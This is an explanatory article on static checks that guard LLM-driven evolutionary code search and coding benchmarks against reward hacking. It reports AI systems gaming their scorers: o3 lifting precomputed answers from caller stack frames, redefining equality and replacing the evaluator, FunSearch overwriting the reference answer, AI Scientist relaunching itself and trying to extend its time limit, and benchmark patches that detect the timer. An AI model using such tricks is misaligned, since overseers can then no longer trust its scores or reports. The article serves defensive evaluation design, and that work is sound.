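# Static checks on evolved code: blocking unsafe, reflective and process-spawning language features

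## What evolved code can reach, and what a static check looks at

Evolutionary program search improves a computer program by repeatedly altering it, scoring each altered version and building on the versions that score best. Today a language model usually makes the alterations. Each program submitted for scoring is a candidate, and the trusted program that runs and scores it is the evaluator. Because the search keeps whatever scores well, a candidate can also succeed by reward hacking, which means raising its score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. One defence is a static check, in which software inspects the candidate's code without running it and rejects the candidate if the code uses language features that reach outside the task.

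*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system, built by the company Sakana AI and its academic partners, that devises, programs and runs machine learning experiments by itself. In one run, it wrote an experiment script containing a system call (a request to the operating system) that launched the script again. The number of Python processes grew out of control until someone intervened. In other runs, the system tried to extend a time limit that its experiments had exceeded, or imported unfamiliar Python libraries.

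The researchers conceded that their code had "minimal direct sandboxing". A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a running program can reach. They recommended strict sandboxing, with containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage. A later paper on the same system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), repeats the story and adds limits on process usage, the only measure aimed directly at runaway copies. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, identify the call as Python's `os.system`. They also describe the setting as a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 wording. The earlier account is probably more reliable.

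Neither list of recommendations includes a static check, although a simple one would have found that call before the script ran. The episode is weak evidence of cheating, because the relaunch gained nothing and a model that had misunderstood whose job it was to start the next run could have written the same line. One advantage of a static check is that it can find such a call without anyone having to determine the motive.

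### Where the check sits in the loop

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the cycle that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search system, shares with its open-source imitation OpenEvolve. The system picks parent programs by score, assembles a prompt around them, asks a language model for a change, runs the result through the evaluator, and stores the program with its score for the next round. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. With a static check added, the cycle becomes:

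alter → **check** → run → score → select → alter again

The static check examines the candidate's text just before the machine executes it. After execution begins, the candidate may already have done anything it is able to do.

Some searches run a static check before evaluation to save computation. Dubey, Rana and colleagues (2026), in *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution*, evolved the short Python program that wraps a fixed image-and-text model and turns its output into answers about charts. Before any work on a graphics processor (GPU) begins, their validator checks that the markers around the editable region are present, the setting for random sampling is not switched on, the name of the underlying model is unchanged, the main function keeps its signature, and the file parses as Python. Two of these rules do more than catch broken files. For example, the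 rule against changing the model's name stops a candidate from raising its score by swapping in a stronger model without improving the program.

A check can also examine where an edit is made. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that modifies its own scaffolding, the trusted core rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the core's own files, before grading. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on automated search for faster computer systems, gives a reason to check this. Reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could only make scoped edits.

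### Why the evaluator is within reach

Suppose the task is to sort a million integers as fast as possible. The evaluator makes the list and sorts it with a trusted routine to get a reference answer. It then reads the clock, calls the candidate's function, reads the clock again and compares the function's output with the reference answer. If they match, the score is the function's speed.

If the candidate runs in the same process as the evaluator, they share memory, including the reference list, the clock function and the comparison. Python doesn't isolate modules within a process, so any code there can look up a function in another module and replace it. Running the candidate in its own process separates the memory, but both processes still run on one machine, often under one user account. The candidate may then be able to overwrite the evaluator's files, interrupt it, or slow it down by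 using too much processor time. Sandboxes are meant to block this kind of interference, and a static check tries to find the language features that make it possible.

**Unsafe code** runs without the language's usual memory and type guarantees. In Rust, whose compiler normally rules out invalid memory access, a programmer can mark a block as unsafe and then read and write raw addresses. Python allows similar access through a standard module for calling C code. A sorting candidate with this access could return the list unsorted and overwrite the reference answer with the same unsorted list, so that the comparison succeeds. It could also make system calls directly, bypassing the library functions whose names a checker would recognise.

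Something close to the first trick has happened. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, Google DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found the memory address of the reference answer and altered the contents to make the answer easier to achieve. He does not say which language feature it used. Unsafe code also has legitimate uses, even in this task, where a sorting routine can run faster if it skips checking that each index is within the list.

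**Reflection** lets a running program inspect or alter itself, its caller or its environment. The best-documented cases are in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. In one case, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast GPU program. Its code searched the chain of functions that had called it, found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the command that makes the scorer wait for the GPU to finish, so the measured time was close to zero. In a second case, o3 redefined the equality test so that its output counted as equal to anything, and in a third it replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always reported success.

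All of these carry over to the sorting task with little change. The candidate can read its caller's variables, find the sorted reference list and return it, or it can replace the clock with one that hardly advances. Neither trick requires raw memory access. METR studied single agents working on tasks, but an evolutionary search would reward the same code just as readily.

**Process spawning** means starting another program from within a running one. The sorting candidate could start the operating system's own sort utility and return its output. This is delegation, having an existing tool do the candidate's work. If the evaluator counts only the processor time of the candidate's own process, it misses the time used by the child process. A child process may also keep running after the time limit stops its parent, or edit a file in which the evaluator keeps its scores. The source-code check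 does not examine the program that gets started, because the command appears in the candidate only as a string of characters.

Code can use one of these features to gain access to another. Code with raw memory access can start a process without naming any process function, and code that uses reflection can look up a process function by a name that appears nowhere in the source. A check that blocks only some of these features may therefore fail to block even those.

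### How a check reads a program

Text matching, the crudest form of static check, searches the source for forbidden strings. It is fast and works even on code that doesn't parse, but it doesn't analyze what the strings mean. A search for `eval(`, the Python function that executes text as code, will also match `model.eval()`, a common command in the PyTorch machine learning library that puts a network into testing mode. The search will miss `eval` if the candidate calls it under another name.

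A checker can inspect the abstract syntax tree (AST) that a parser produces from the source, in which imports, calls and attributes are separate, labelled items. This lets it distinguish a call to the built-in `eval` from a call to a method with the same name, and ignore comments. It cannot detect a name that the program assembles while running, or what a permitted library does internally.

Text matching is still useful when a syntax tree is available. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes an agent that controls laboratory equipment through code notebooks. Notebooks accept shell-command shortcuts that are not valid Python, so a Python parser would fail on them. The agent's scanner therefore searches the text for these shortcuts first, then searches the tree for code evaluation, process spawning and changes to the environment.

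A compiler flag can make the compiler do the check. Rust's compiler can treat any unsafe block in a package as an error, and it is likely to analyze the language more precisely than an outside tool. But the setting applies only to the candidate's own package, not the libraries it calls.

Finally, a checker can inspect the compiled file. Such files usually list the outside functions they need, including a process-starting function that came from a library and never appeared in the source. This list is harder to interpret than source code, because a large library may bring in a suspicious function that the candidate never calls, and a program that makes its system calls directly may not list anything.

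Whatever the checker reads, it needs a list to compare against. A denylist names forbidden features and accepts everything else; an allowlist names permitted features and rejects everything else. The difference shows when something turns up that the author of the list had not thought of, since a denylist lets it through and an allowlist stops it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), another automated research system, uses both:

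- a denylist of calls, among them `os.system` and `subprocess.run`, and of built-in functions that execute text as code
- a denylist of modules, including those for processes, network connections and calls into C
- an allowlist of imports.

The other checks are still needed alongside the allowlist, because code can call Python's built-in functions without an import, and because the `os` module contains harmless functions for handling file paths as well as the one that runs shell commands. The harmless functions are presumably why `os` is not on the list of banned modules. Libraries on the allowlist can also be a risk, since the system's container comes with more than 80 scientific packages, any of which might offer its own way to start a process. The designers run every experiment inside that container, with the network off by default during execution, so they evidently don't expect the code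 check to be enough by itself.

### Why no static check can be right every time

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly answer a question about what a program computes for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. A similar argument applies to what a program does while it runs. Suppose a candidate carries out an arbitrary calculation and then, if the calculation ends, copies the reference answer. A perfect checker for copying would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

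The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text. For example, a machine can determine in milliseconds whether a call to `os.system` occurs in the syntax tree. A static check therefore looks for certain features in the code, although its designer wants to know whether the candidate will tamper with its score. This substitution allows two kinds of error. A false accept is a candidate that the check passes but should have blocked, and a false reject is one that it blocks but should have passed, such as a legitimate sorting routine that uses unsafe code to save time.

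A static check can keep out every cheat. A check that rejects every candidate has no false accepts, and a more useful one can reject only the candidates it cannot show to be harmless. Such a check still produces false rejects, which in a search for fast or unusual programs may include the candidates the search was set up to find. A time limit on each candidate does not solve this problem, because using the limit to settle what a candidate does with a given input requires running the candidate, and the check is then no longer static.

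Plenty of reward hacking uses no suspicious language feature, so a check against a list of features will also miss it. Novikov's list of FunSearch's tricks includes changing the input arguments, returning complex numbers where the scorer was written for ordinary ones, and returning vectors whose entries are all the same. In the sorting task, an evaluator that only tests whether the output is in ascending order will accept an empty list.

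Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. Their search evolved rules for which entries a language model should drop from its working memory to save space. Each candidate was supposed to return only the entries worth keeping. One mutation deleted a few characters of ordinary list-handling code, so the function returned every entry. The model therefore performed as well as it does with its memory intact, and the candidate scored 95.6. Two of the search runs ended on such programs, which scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a fuller test once repaired. The researchers already had a static check of syntax and imports, which nearly all well-formed candidates passed, and no list of banned functions would have helped. The fix was a line in the evaluator that counts the returned entries.

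### Why a rare miss is enough

A mail filter that misses one bad message in ten is tolerable, since each miss costs one bad message. Selection changes the sums. Suppose that a search produces N candidates, that a share p of them cheat, and that the check misses a share m of the cheats. The chance that a given candidate is an uncaught cheat is then p × m. If the candidates are independent of one another, the chance that none of the N is an uncaught cheat is (1 − pm)^N, and so

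chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − pm)^N.

With illustrative values of N = 1,000, p = 1% and m = 10%, this comes to about 63%. To lower the chance to 5% with the same N and p, the check would have to catch about 99.5% of cheats. The last two rows of the table replace the invented p with measured rates, but m is assumed in every row.

| Source of p | N | p | m (assumed) | Chance that at least one gets through |
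|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Invented, stricter check | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| METR, o3 on one suite of tasks | 1,000 | 0.7% | 10% | 50% |
| Ishibashi and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex | 338 | 7.8% | 10% | 93% |

The value of p depends on the model and the task, as the measured rates show. Ishibashi and colleagues had a second, cheaper model read each scored candidate and flag those that exploited the evaluator, so their 7.8% is a rate of flags, some of which may be mistaken. The rate was 16.6% in a variant where the searching model could consult a database of earlier attempts. It was zero when the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did the searching, and that model's runs without a detector also ended on believable scores. They tried only one task, with two runs per setting. METR found o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one suite and in every run on one task from another.

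Independence is the weaker assumption. Candidates descend from one another and share much of their code. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 search runs and found that about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same search had earlier deleted. A static check also always returns the same verdict on the same code, so m reflects which kinds of cheat the check cannot detect.

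In the extreme case, all the cheats in a run are of one kind. If the check misses one kind in ten, it catches either all of them or none. The chance that at least one gets through drops from 63% to about 10%, but when any do, around ten get through, rather than the one or two typical when misses are independent. With this sort of correlation, the formula overestimates how often a search goes wrong and underestimates how many cheats get through when it does.

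Other departures from independence raise the risk. Only accepted candidates can leave descendants, and each may leave many, so over a long run the search drifts towards code that the check misses. The rate of cheating can also change during a run. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that the share of optimisations that raised the visible score without any gain on held-back tasks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. That share includes ordinary overfitting as well as tampering, so it is better evidence that cheating increased than of how much it increased.

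A cheating program that the check misses can spread through later candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues used a geometry puzzle in which the best legitimate scores are about 2.636. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no detector, the highest score that the system recognised was above ten billion. Each of their five sub-populations holds up to five programs, and 70% of parents come from the top fifth by score, which is one program when the sub-population is full. A successful cheat would therefore be the parent of about 70% of the next candidates in its sub-population, and every 50 candidates the system copies the top scorers to neighbouring sub-populations.

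An evolutionary search can lose a legitimate program when it finds a higher-scoring one that breaks the rules. In a longer run by Poudel and colleagues, the best program at iteration 1,073 was legitimate and scored 90.7, close to the best rule they found by any method. By iteration 1,264, a new program led with 95.6, and the search had not kept the legitimate one. The search had rewritten a function outside the editable region and removed the same few characters as before. Comments in the file marked the function as off limits, but the software did not protect it.

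## Lists of forbidden names in Python: Google's AlphaEvolve guidance and AST-GUARD

Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to its customers, who write evaluators for their own problems. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of the product's documentation, advises them to put a static check in front of the scoring. The evaluator parses each candidate into a syntax tree, looks for seven names, and returns `None` instead of a score if it finds any of them. The page doesn't explain its choice of names, but the reasons are fairly clear from what each one reaches:

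- `sys` exposes the state of the running Python interpreter, including its table of loaded modules. A candidate that shares a process with the evaluator can find the evaluator's own module there.
- `os` reaches files, environment variables and other processes. The AI Scientist's script relaunched itself through it.
- `inspect` reads source code and the chain of calling functions, including the callers' variables. It would suit the kind of search that METR saw o3 make for an answer the scorer had already computed.
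- `eval` and `exec` run a string of text as Python code.
- `getattr` and `setattr` read and write an attribute whose name the program supplies as a string.

The list bans the modules `sys`, `os` and `inspect` because of what they give access to, and the four built-in functions because they accept strings. A program can assemble a string while it runs, so a name passed this way need not appear in the syntax tree. If the list left out `eval`, a program could easily use it to get around the ban on `os`.

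A customer who copies the list unchanged will block some reflection and one route to process spawning, but the list omits the standard modules for starting processes and for calling C code, and the built-in function that opens files. Banning `setattr` is also insufficient, because an ordinary assignment statement can replace a function in another module without using any name on the list. Google may intend the seven names as examples, since the page gives them in brackets after the words "forbidden primitives".

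### The companion measures

Google Cloud recommends four more measures alongside the name check. One is to check that the code outside the editable block has not changed, by comparing either its text or its syntax tree. Poudel and colleagues lost a legitimate program to a rewrite outside that block, which this comparison would have stopped. Comparing text is stricter, since the tree doesn't record comments or spacing. It may be simpler to paste only the candidate's block into a clean copy of the file, so that no comparison is needed.

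The evaluator can also run the evolved function twice on the same input and require identical output. This catches a candidate that outputs random guesses and happened to be right once. It also rejects a legitimate randomised algorithm unless it fixes its random seed. A sorting candidate that copies the reference answer still passes, because the copy is the same both times.

The page also suggests checking the run time, since a candidate that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer. A minimum run time would also have flagged o3's near-zero timing on METR's GPU task, but it would miss a candidate that slowed the clock less. The minimum also has to suit the task, because legitimate code can handle a small input in microseconds.

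Finally, Google advises keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model never sees, which makes it harder for the model to write code aimed at a particular weakness in the scorer. But the program the model writes may run in the same process as the scoring code, where it can look for that code. Keeping the scoring logic hidden therefore depends on the ban on `inspect` or, better, on running the program in a separate process.

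### What a rejected candidate returns

A second page, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, divides an evaluator into three tiers: checks on whether the code should run, tests of whether its output is correct, and measurements of how well it performs. Static analysis belongs to the first tier. The page recommends giving a candidate that fails this tier a large negative score, such as -10000 or -100000, whereas the reward-hacking page recommends `None`.

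According to the second page, AlphaEvolve ignores programs that have such scores or return `None`. If so, the choice makes no difference in AlphaEvolve, because a rejected candidate leaves no descendants either way. However, the same page also recommends these scores as a penalty in the fitness function for candidates that fail the correctness tests, which suggests that AlphaEvolve does rank them against other scores.

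The two kinds of rejection have different effects in a search that treats -10000 as an ordinary score. The penalised program stays in the database, and a search that sometimes picks low-scoring parents for variety may build on it. The penalty also distorts averages. If 99 programs score 90 and one scores -10000, the mean is about -11, which would mislead any part of the search that uses it.

The penalty can also be the wrong size for the problem. If the score is the negative of a delivery route's length, a valid route of 12,000 kilometres scores -12,000 and ranks below a rejected program given -10,000. The penalty must replace the score, because subtracting it may have no effect. In the geometry search by Ishibashi and colleagues, the top score passed ten billion, and subtracting 10,000 would have left that program in first place.

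Discarding the candidate avoids all of these problems but gives the search no signal to guide it. For correctness tests, Google Cloud therefore recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8 to show that it is close. An all-or-nothing verdict is safer for forbidden names, because partial credit would reward a candidate for each name it removed, even if it still did the same thing another way.

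*CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of discarding candidate programs, using unit tests instead of a list of forbidden names. The system it describes, built at Salesforce, improves programs in Java and in Apex, the company's own language. It discards any candidate that falls below a threshold on the build, the unit tests or static checks. In searches of 20 iterations on Apex code, keeping only the programs that passed every unit test raised the average score from 0.65 to 0.85, but the best score only from 0.9415 to 0.9419. The paper describes the average as covering all generated programs. If it leaves out the discarded ones, part of the rise comes from removing low scorers. It is safer to conclude that discarding programs did not lower the best score.

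CodeEvolve can also repair a failed candidate. An agent shows the compiler and test errors to a language model, asks for a fix and runs the tests again. This raised the number of programs passing every test from 13.6 to 19.5 out of 20. Repair would be riskier after a forbidden-name check. It could save a candidate that used `getattr` harmlessly, but it would also show the model which name to avoid when writing code that evades the check. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve doesn't use the failure type and logs as a search signal, so a rejection there would have neither effect.

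### A small checker and five candidates

The following program applies Google's list. It takes the candidate's source as text and never runs it unless the check finds nothing.

```python
import ast

FORBIDDEN = {"sys", "os", "inspect",
             "eval", "exec", "getattr", "setattr"}

def find_forbidden(source):
    found = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
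            names = [item.name.split(".")[0] for item in node.names]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            names = [(node.module or "").split(".")[0]]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.Name):
            names = [node.id]
        else:
            names = []
        found.update(n for n in names if n in FORBIDDEN)
    return found

def evaluate(source):
    if find_forbidden(source):
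        return None
    return run_and_score(source)
```

The checker builds the syntax tree with `ast.parse` and visits every node with `ast.walk`, checking both forms of import statement and all plain names. For imports, it takes the part of the module's name before the first dot, so `os.path` counts as `os`. It reads the module's original name, so importing `os` under another name doesn't avoid the check. It checks every plain name, not only those in calls, so it also catches code that gives `eval` a second name, because the line that does so has to mention `eval`. However, it also rejects a candidate with a harmless variable called `os`.

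The table applies the checker to five toy candidates for the sorting task.

| Candidate | What the checker finds | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort, with a comment that mentions `eval` | Nothing, because the parser drops comments | Runs | Yes |
| Merge sort that calls a method named `eval` on an object of its own | Nothing, because a method's name is an attribute and not a plain name | Runs | Yes |
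| Merge sort that imports `inspect` and prints the name of its caller | The import | `None` | Yes |
| Merge sort that reads a tuning constant with `getattr(config, "cutoff", 32)` | The name `getattr` | `None` | No: false reject |
| A function that hands the list to another program, using a standard module that is not on the list | Nothing | Runs | No: false accept |

A text search would also have rejected the first two candidates. The syntax-tree checker's one false rejection, `getattr(config, "cutoff", 32)`, is avoidable, because the attribute's name is written out in the call and the checker can read it from the tree as easily as in `config.cutoff`. A better rule would reject `getattr` only when its second argument is computed or is a string on a list of forbidden attributes. This takes a few more lines of code and would allow one of the most common idioms in Python.

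The false accept is harder to fix. The candidate delegates its work through a feature missing from the list. Adding the module to the list fixes this case but not the next one, and attempts to restrict Python by blocking one route at a time have a poor record.

### AST-GUARD: a longer list

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, use a much longer list. Their system searches over "harnesses", the Python code that builds a language model's prompts, routes its calls and interprets its answers. Claude Code, a coding agent, writes the candidate harnesses. The score combines the accuracy of the answers, the number of tokens used, and how well the model refuses unsafe requests while still helping with safe ones.

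Before any candidate runs, a checker called AST-GUARD parses it and applies four rules:

- **Imports.** It rejects modules for handling files (`pathlib`, `glob`, `shutil`, `tempfile`), using the network (`socket`, `http`, `urllib`, `requests`), starting or signalling processes (`subprocess`, `signal`), running tasks side by side (`threading`, `asyncio`) and calling C code (`ctypes`). It also rejects `sys`, `os`, `importlib`, which loads modules by name, and some others that the paper does not list.
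- **Calls.** It rejects `exec`, `eval`, `compile`, `__import__`, `open`, `input`, `breakpoint`, `exit`, `globals`, `locals`, `getattr`, `setattr` and `delattr`.
- **Attributes.** It rejects `system`, `popen`, `Popen`, `check_output`, `listdir`, `rmtree`, `communicate` and `urlopen`.
- **Structure.** The file must define a class called `Harness` with the methods `__init__` and `run`.

This list covers most of what Google's leaves out. Besides the extra modules, it bans `open`, the built-in function for files, and `globals` and `locals`, which expose a program's variables by name. Of Google's seven names, only `inspect` is missing, and it may be among the unnamed modules.

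Unlike the other bans, the attribute rule checks only the name after the dot, so it catches `system` even if the candidate obtained the `os` module in an unexpected way. It also rejects any use of a harmless object's `communicate` method. The rule doesn't ban `run`, the usual function for starting a process with `subprocess`. It could hardly do so, since every harness must have a method with that name.

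AST-GUARD adjusts its lists to the task, at three levels of risk. The "strict" level, for coding and database queries, lets the candidate import only from a short allowlist. The "light" level, for classifying text, answering multiple-choice questions, checking facts and finding names in text, combines the standard bans with a broader allowlist. The "minimal" level, for mathematics, permits `eval` and `compile` so that a harness can evaluate an expression such as "3*(4+5)".

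This exception weakens the other rules for mathematics. AST-GUARD can detect that a candidate passes a string to `eval`, but it can't check what the string will contain, and the string may use banned features. Python's `ast.literal_eval`, which reads only fixed values such as numbers and lists, wouldn't be enough here because it can't evaluate general arithmetic. A small parser in the trusted code that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs would be enough, without giving candidates `eval`.

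#### The gates and the sandbox

AST-GUARD is the first of four gates. The second runs each remaining candidate on three dummy examples, with canned replies in place of the language model's. This catches about 90% of malformed candidates in under a second, without paying for any model calls. The third gate runs the candidate on 50 real examples within a fixed budget, and the fourth drops candidates whose combined score falls too far below the best so far. A candidate that passes all four replaces the current best only if it scores strictly higher.

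The check must come before the dummy run because the second gate imports the candidate's file, and Python executes a file's top-level code on import. When the first gate rejects a candidate, the system logs it and continues the search.

The light sandbox behind these gates limits each call to 30 seconds and each run to 300 seconds, 200 model calls and 100,000 tokens. It clears the environment variables except for the search path, so the candidate can't read any passwords or access keys stored there. It also starts the candidate in the temporary directory, but this doesn't stop it from opening files elsewhere by their full paths. The description doesn't mention any block on file or network access, so safety depends mostly on the name list.

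Passing AST-GUARD shows only that a harness doesn't use the listed names. That isn't enough to support Mukherjee and Tanjim's claim that the harnesses they release, which they say have passed AST-GUARD, "cannot perform filesystem or network operations". For example, their harnesses for database queries test the queries in an SQLite database held in memory, but Python's SQLite module can also open database files on disk.

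Their best harness for coding tasks begins by recording the installed packages, system information and directory structure. A Python program would normally get these from `sys`, `os` or `glob`, all of which are banned. The information may have come from the trusted code or from a permitted library. If it came from a library, the candidate got information that the ban was supposed to withhold.

#### What the numbers show

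For each type of task, the agent made about 100 proposals, and about 30 passed all four gates. The paper doesn't report how many AST-GUARD rejected, and the search was not run without the check, so the check's effect was not measured.

Two other results don't measure AST-GUARD's effect, though they could be mistaken for doing so. The first is a drop in the safety score from 0.781 to 0.716 when the researchers removed a file of safety instructions from the agent's prompt. That score measures how the wrapped model responds to unsafe requests, and AST-GUARD stayed in place throughout. The second is a "code-structural" score, on which MoMHa gets a perfect 1.00 for every type of task. This score consists of six checks much like AST-GUARD's, so any candidate that passes AST-GUARD is bound to do well.

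The comparison on that second score hints at what a search produces when its code isn't checked. An earlier system, which searched the same kind of code for accuracy alone, averaged 0.62 over seven types of task. It scored zero on two of them because none of its candidates parsed, and those two zeros account for about three-quarters of its shortfall from 1. Most of the rest came from text classification, where it scored 0.50, and a little from coding, where it scored 0.83. The paper attributes these lower scores to banned attributes and missing `Harness` classes, without separating their effects. The unguarded search evidently produced some forbidden code, but code that didn't parse lowered its average much more.

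The clearest evidence about AST-GUARD concerns how it can hold back a search. In a side experiment, Mukherjee and Tanjim tried other models for writing the candidates. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the original model or better. GPT-5.4 kept calling `getattr`, which AST-GUARD bans, so AST-GUARD rejected its candidates for mathematics and coding. On both tasks the search fell back on its starting program and scored close to zero, while the other models scored 0.10 to 0.24 on mathematics and 0.37 to 0.61 on coding. On a third task, where the ban didn't cause this problem, GPT-5.4 scored 0.71, against 0.53 for the original model.

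The paper doesn't show the rejected code. However, `getattr` is ordinarily used to read an optional attribute with a default value, and a harness that handles replies from a language model often needs to do this, so the rejections were probably false positives. If so, one entry on the list ruined two searches out of three. The researchers still conclude that their framework works whichever model writes the candidates, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

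### Twenty-nine checks on control policies

An audit of evolved programs for steel rolling examines in more detail what a candidate may write to. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write short Python functions that control a simulated rolling mill. Each function receives the state of a hot steel slab and returns how much to flatten it, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The candidates run in a restricted environment that offers only the `math` and `numpy` modules.

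The audit begins with 29 checks on the syntax tree. Most of them concern quality, such as unguarded divisions, outputs outside the permitted range or a missing return value. Six concern security, and cover:

- imports
- `exec` and `eval`
- reading and writing files
- attributes with double underscores, which lead into Python's internals
- names outside an allowlist
- modules outside an allowlist, together with assignments to attributes of anything not on it.

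The rule about assignments catches code that stores state on the function itself, which language models tend to write. A Python function is an object, so a program can attach values to it that last from one call to the next. A controller might store its previous setting this way, under a name such as `heuristic.prev_hr`. Siboni and colleagues require a policy whose output depends only on its current inputs. Stored state breaks that requirement and undermines an audit that tests the function one input at a time.

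Stored state can also affect scoring. The evaluator runs each candidate on the same eight scenarios, so a function that remembers earlier calls could work out which scenario it is in and behave accordingly. Checking every assignment to an attribute also catches assignments that replace a function in another module, which Google's ban on `setattr` misses.

#### What the audit found

Siboni and colleagues made 52 search runs, totalling 730 iterations. They report, without saying how many, that some runs contained state stored on the function object or access to double-underscore attributes, and they take this as confirmation that the check is useful. Their detailed figures cover 174 programs: 18 from the most successful of the 52 runs and 156 from a separate series of searches. None of the 174 had an "error"-level finding.

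In the most successful run, no program stored state on the function object. One stored it in a global variable, which has the same effect, and a different check flagged it. A list of forbidden features has to cover each way of achieving the same effect separately.

The allowlist of names produced false warnings in the same run. From the seventh iteration on, the programs defined small helper functions inside the main function, and the check did not recognise the helpers' names. The best program of all 52 runs appeared at the eighth iteration, and the search would have lost it if the audit had rejected programs for warnings. Rejecting only for errors would have excluded none of the 174 programs.

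The researchers suggest running the audit inside the search loop, which would be fast enough because the audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program. The harder problem is deciding which findings should block a candidate. Across the 174 programs, the number of warnings rose slightly with the score (a correlation of 0.16), because better programs tend to be longer and set off more checks. A limit on warnings would therefore be slightly more likely to reject high-scoring programs than low-scoring ones.

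The audit also contained mistakes. Beyond the syntax checks, it tests each program on random inputs and tries to prove certain properties. When Siboni and colleagues first ran it on the whole collection, errors in the test inputs made 22 programs look faulty. A flaw in the prover also produced invalid proofs, for 63 programs, that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. The proofs used values that the code did not compute. The best program was among the 63, and it breaks that rule. The researchers found these defects by auditing many programs at once, which is a good way to test any static check before relying on it.

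### Instructing the model instead

Some systems prompt the model to avoid dangerous features. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works with models that train themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. This isn't evolutionary program search, but it also generates and runs code with little human involvement. The model is prompted not to use "dangerous modules/functions such as" `os`, `sys`, `subprocess`, `eval` or `exec`, and not to manipulate its own reward. A second language model reviews the work, and its comments go into later prompts.

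Shi and colleagues compared the written rules alone with the rules plus the reviewer, on six models. One of their tests measures how often a model resists a temptation to hack its reward. Adding the rules alone changed that rate by between -2 and +10 percentage points, and adding the reviewer raised it by a further 2 to 29 points. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because every reported rate is a multiple of 1/41, so 2.4 points is probably a single test question. They did not count how often the models used the forbidden modules, and the ban is one line in a long prompt. The results favour supervision over written rules in general, but do not show whether that line had any effect.

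MoMHa allows a more direct comparison because it uses both methods. Its prompt files list the banned names, and AST-GUARD then enforces the list. GPT-5.4 presumably had the same files as the other models, but it still called `getattr`. An instruction is still worth including alongside a check, because candidates that follow it avoid false rejects. It can also forbid behavior that has no particular syntax, such as manipulating the reward. But it tells the model which names the checker looks for, and a search that optimizes for score could exploit that.

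*AutoResearchClaw* enforces its lists and uses a container as a backup. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on the operating system. Its search evolves Python programs that protect AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Two Linux mechanisms, Landlock and seccomp, prevent each candidate from starting processes or threads, using the network, or reading anything except its own files and Python's standard library. These limits apply whatever the source code contains, so candidates can use `getattr` freely.

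Wang and colleagues use static checks for things the operating system can't evaluate. One check rejects links to other files, paths that lead out of the candidate's directory, and compiled Python files, which a source-code checker could not read. Another, used in some runs, searches the source for the benchmark's identifiers and for text copied from its attacks. A candidate containing either could score well by recognising the test, without using any suspicious language feature.

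## SWE-fficiency: detecting code that inspects its caller

A denylist can target one way of cheating and leave widely used features such as `getattr` alone. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi et al., 2026) describes such a list for a benchmark of 498 tasks that involve speeding up real Python libraries. Each task comes from a past change in which a human expert made an operation faster in one of nine libraries, including NumPy, pandas and matplotlib. A language model receives the library as it was before that change and a short script, called the workload, that runs the slow operation. The model must edit the library so that the workload runs faster and the library still passes its existing tests. The score is the model's speedup divided by the expert's, so a model that makes the workload 1.2 times faster where the expert made it 5 times faster scores 0.24.

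The patches come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, rather than from an evolutionary search. Each agent submits one patch per task, so later patches don't inherit a successful cheat. The scoring problem is still the same, because a trusted script runs untrusted code in its own process and scores it higher for running faster. An agent can also time the workload repeatedly while it works and keep the edits that make it faster.

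### Patches that recognise the timer

While developing the benchmark, Ma and colleagues found patches that sped up the workload only when the benchmark was timing it. The patched code examined the chain of functions that had called it. If it found `timeit`, Python's standard timing module, or a function named `workload`, the name used in the benchmark's scripts, it took a shortcut or returned a stored result.

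The library's tests don't catch this because the benchmark runs them separately from the workload. The patch runs the ordinary slow code during the tests, which gives correct answers, and takes the shortcut when the workload is being timed.

The patches got this information from stack frames. Each time a Python function starts, the interpreter creates a frame, which records the function's local variables, its name and file, the line it has reached, and a link to the frame of its caller. A program that follows these links can list every call that led to the current line. For a pandas function called `to_dict`, the chain might look like this:

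- in a timed run: `timeit` → `workload` → `to_dict`
- in a test: test runner → `test_to_dict` → `to_dict`

Python exposes frames because programming tools need them. An error message lists the calls that led to the error, and a debugger shows the variables of each function in the call chain.

The o3 program that METR caught used the same links to find a finished answer among its callers' variables. An evaluator can prevent that by keeping the answer in another process. The SWE-fficiency patches needed only the caller's name, which is available whenever the timing loop and the library run in the same process.

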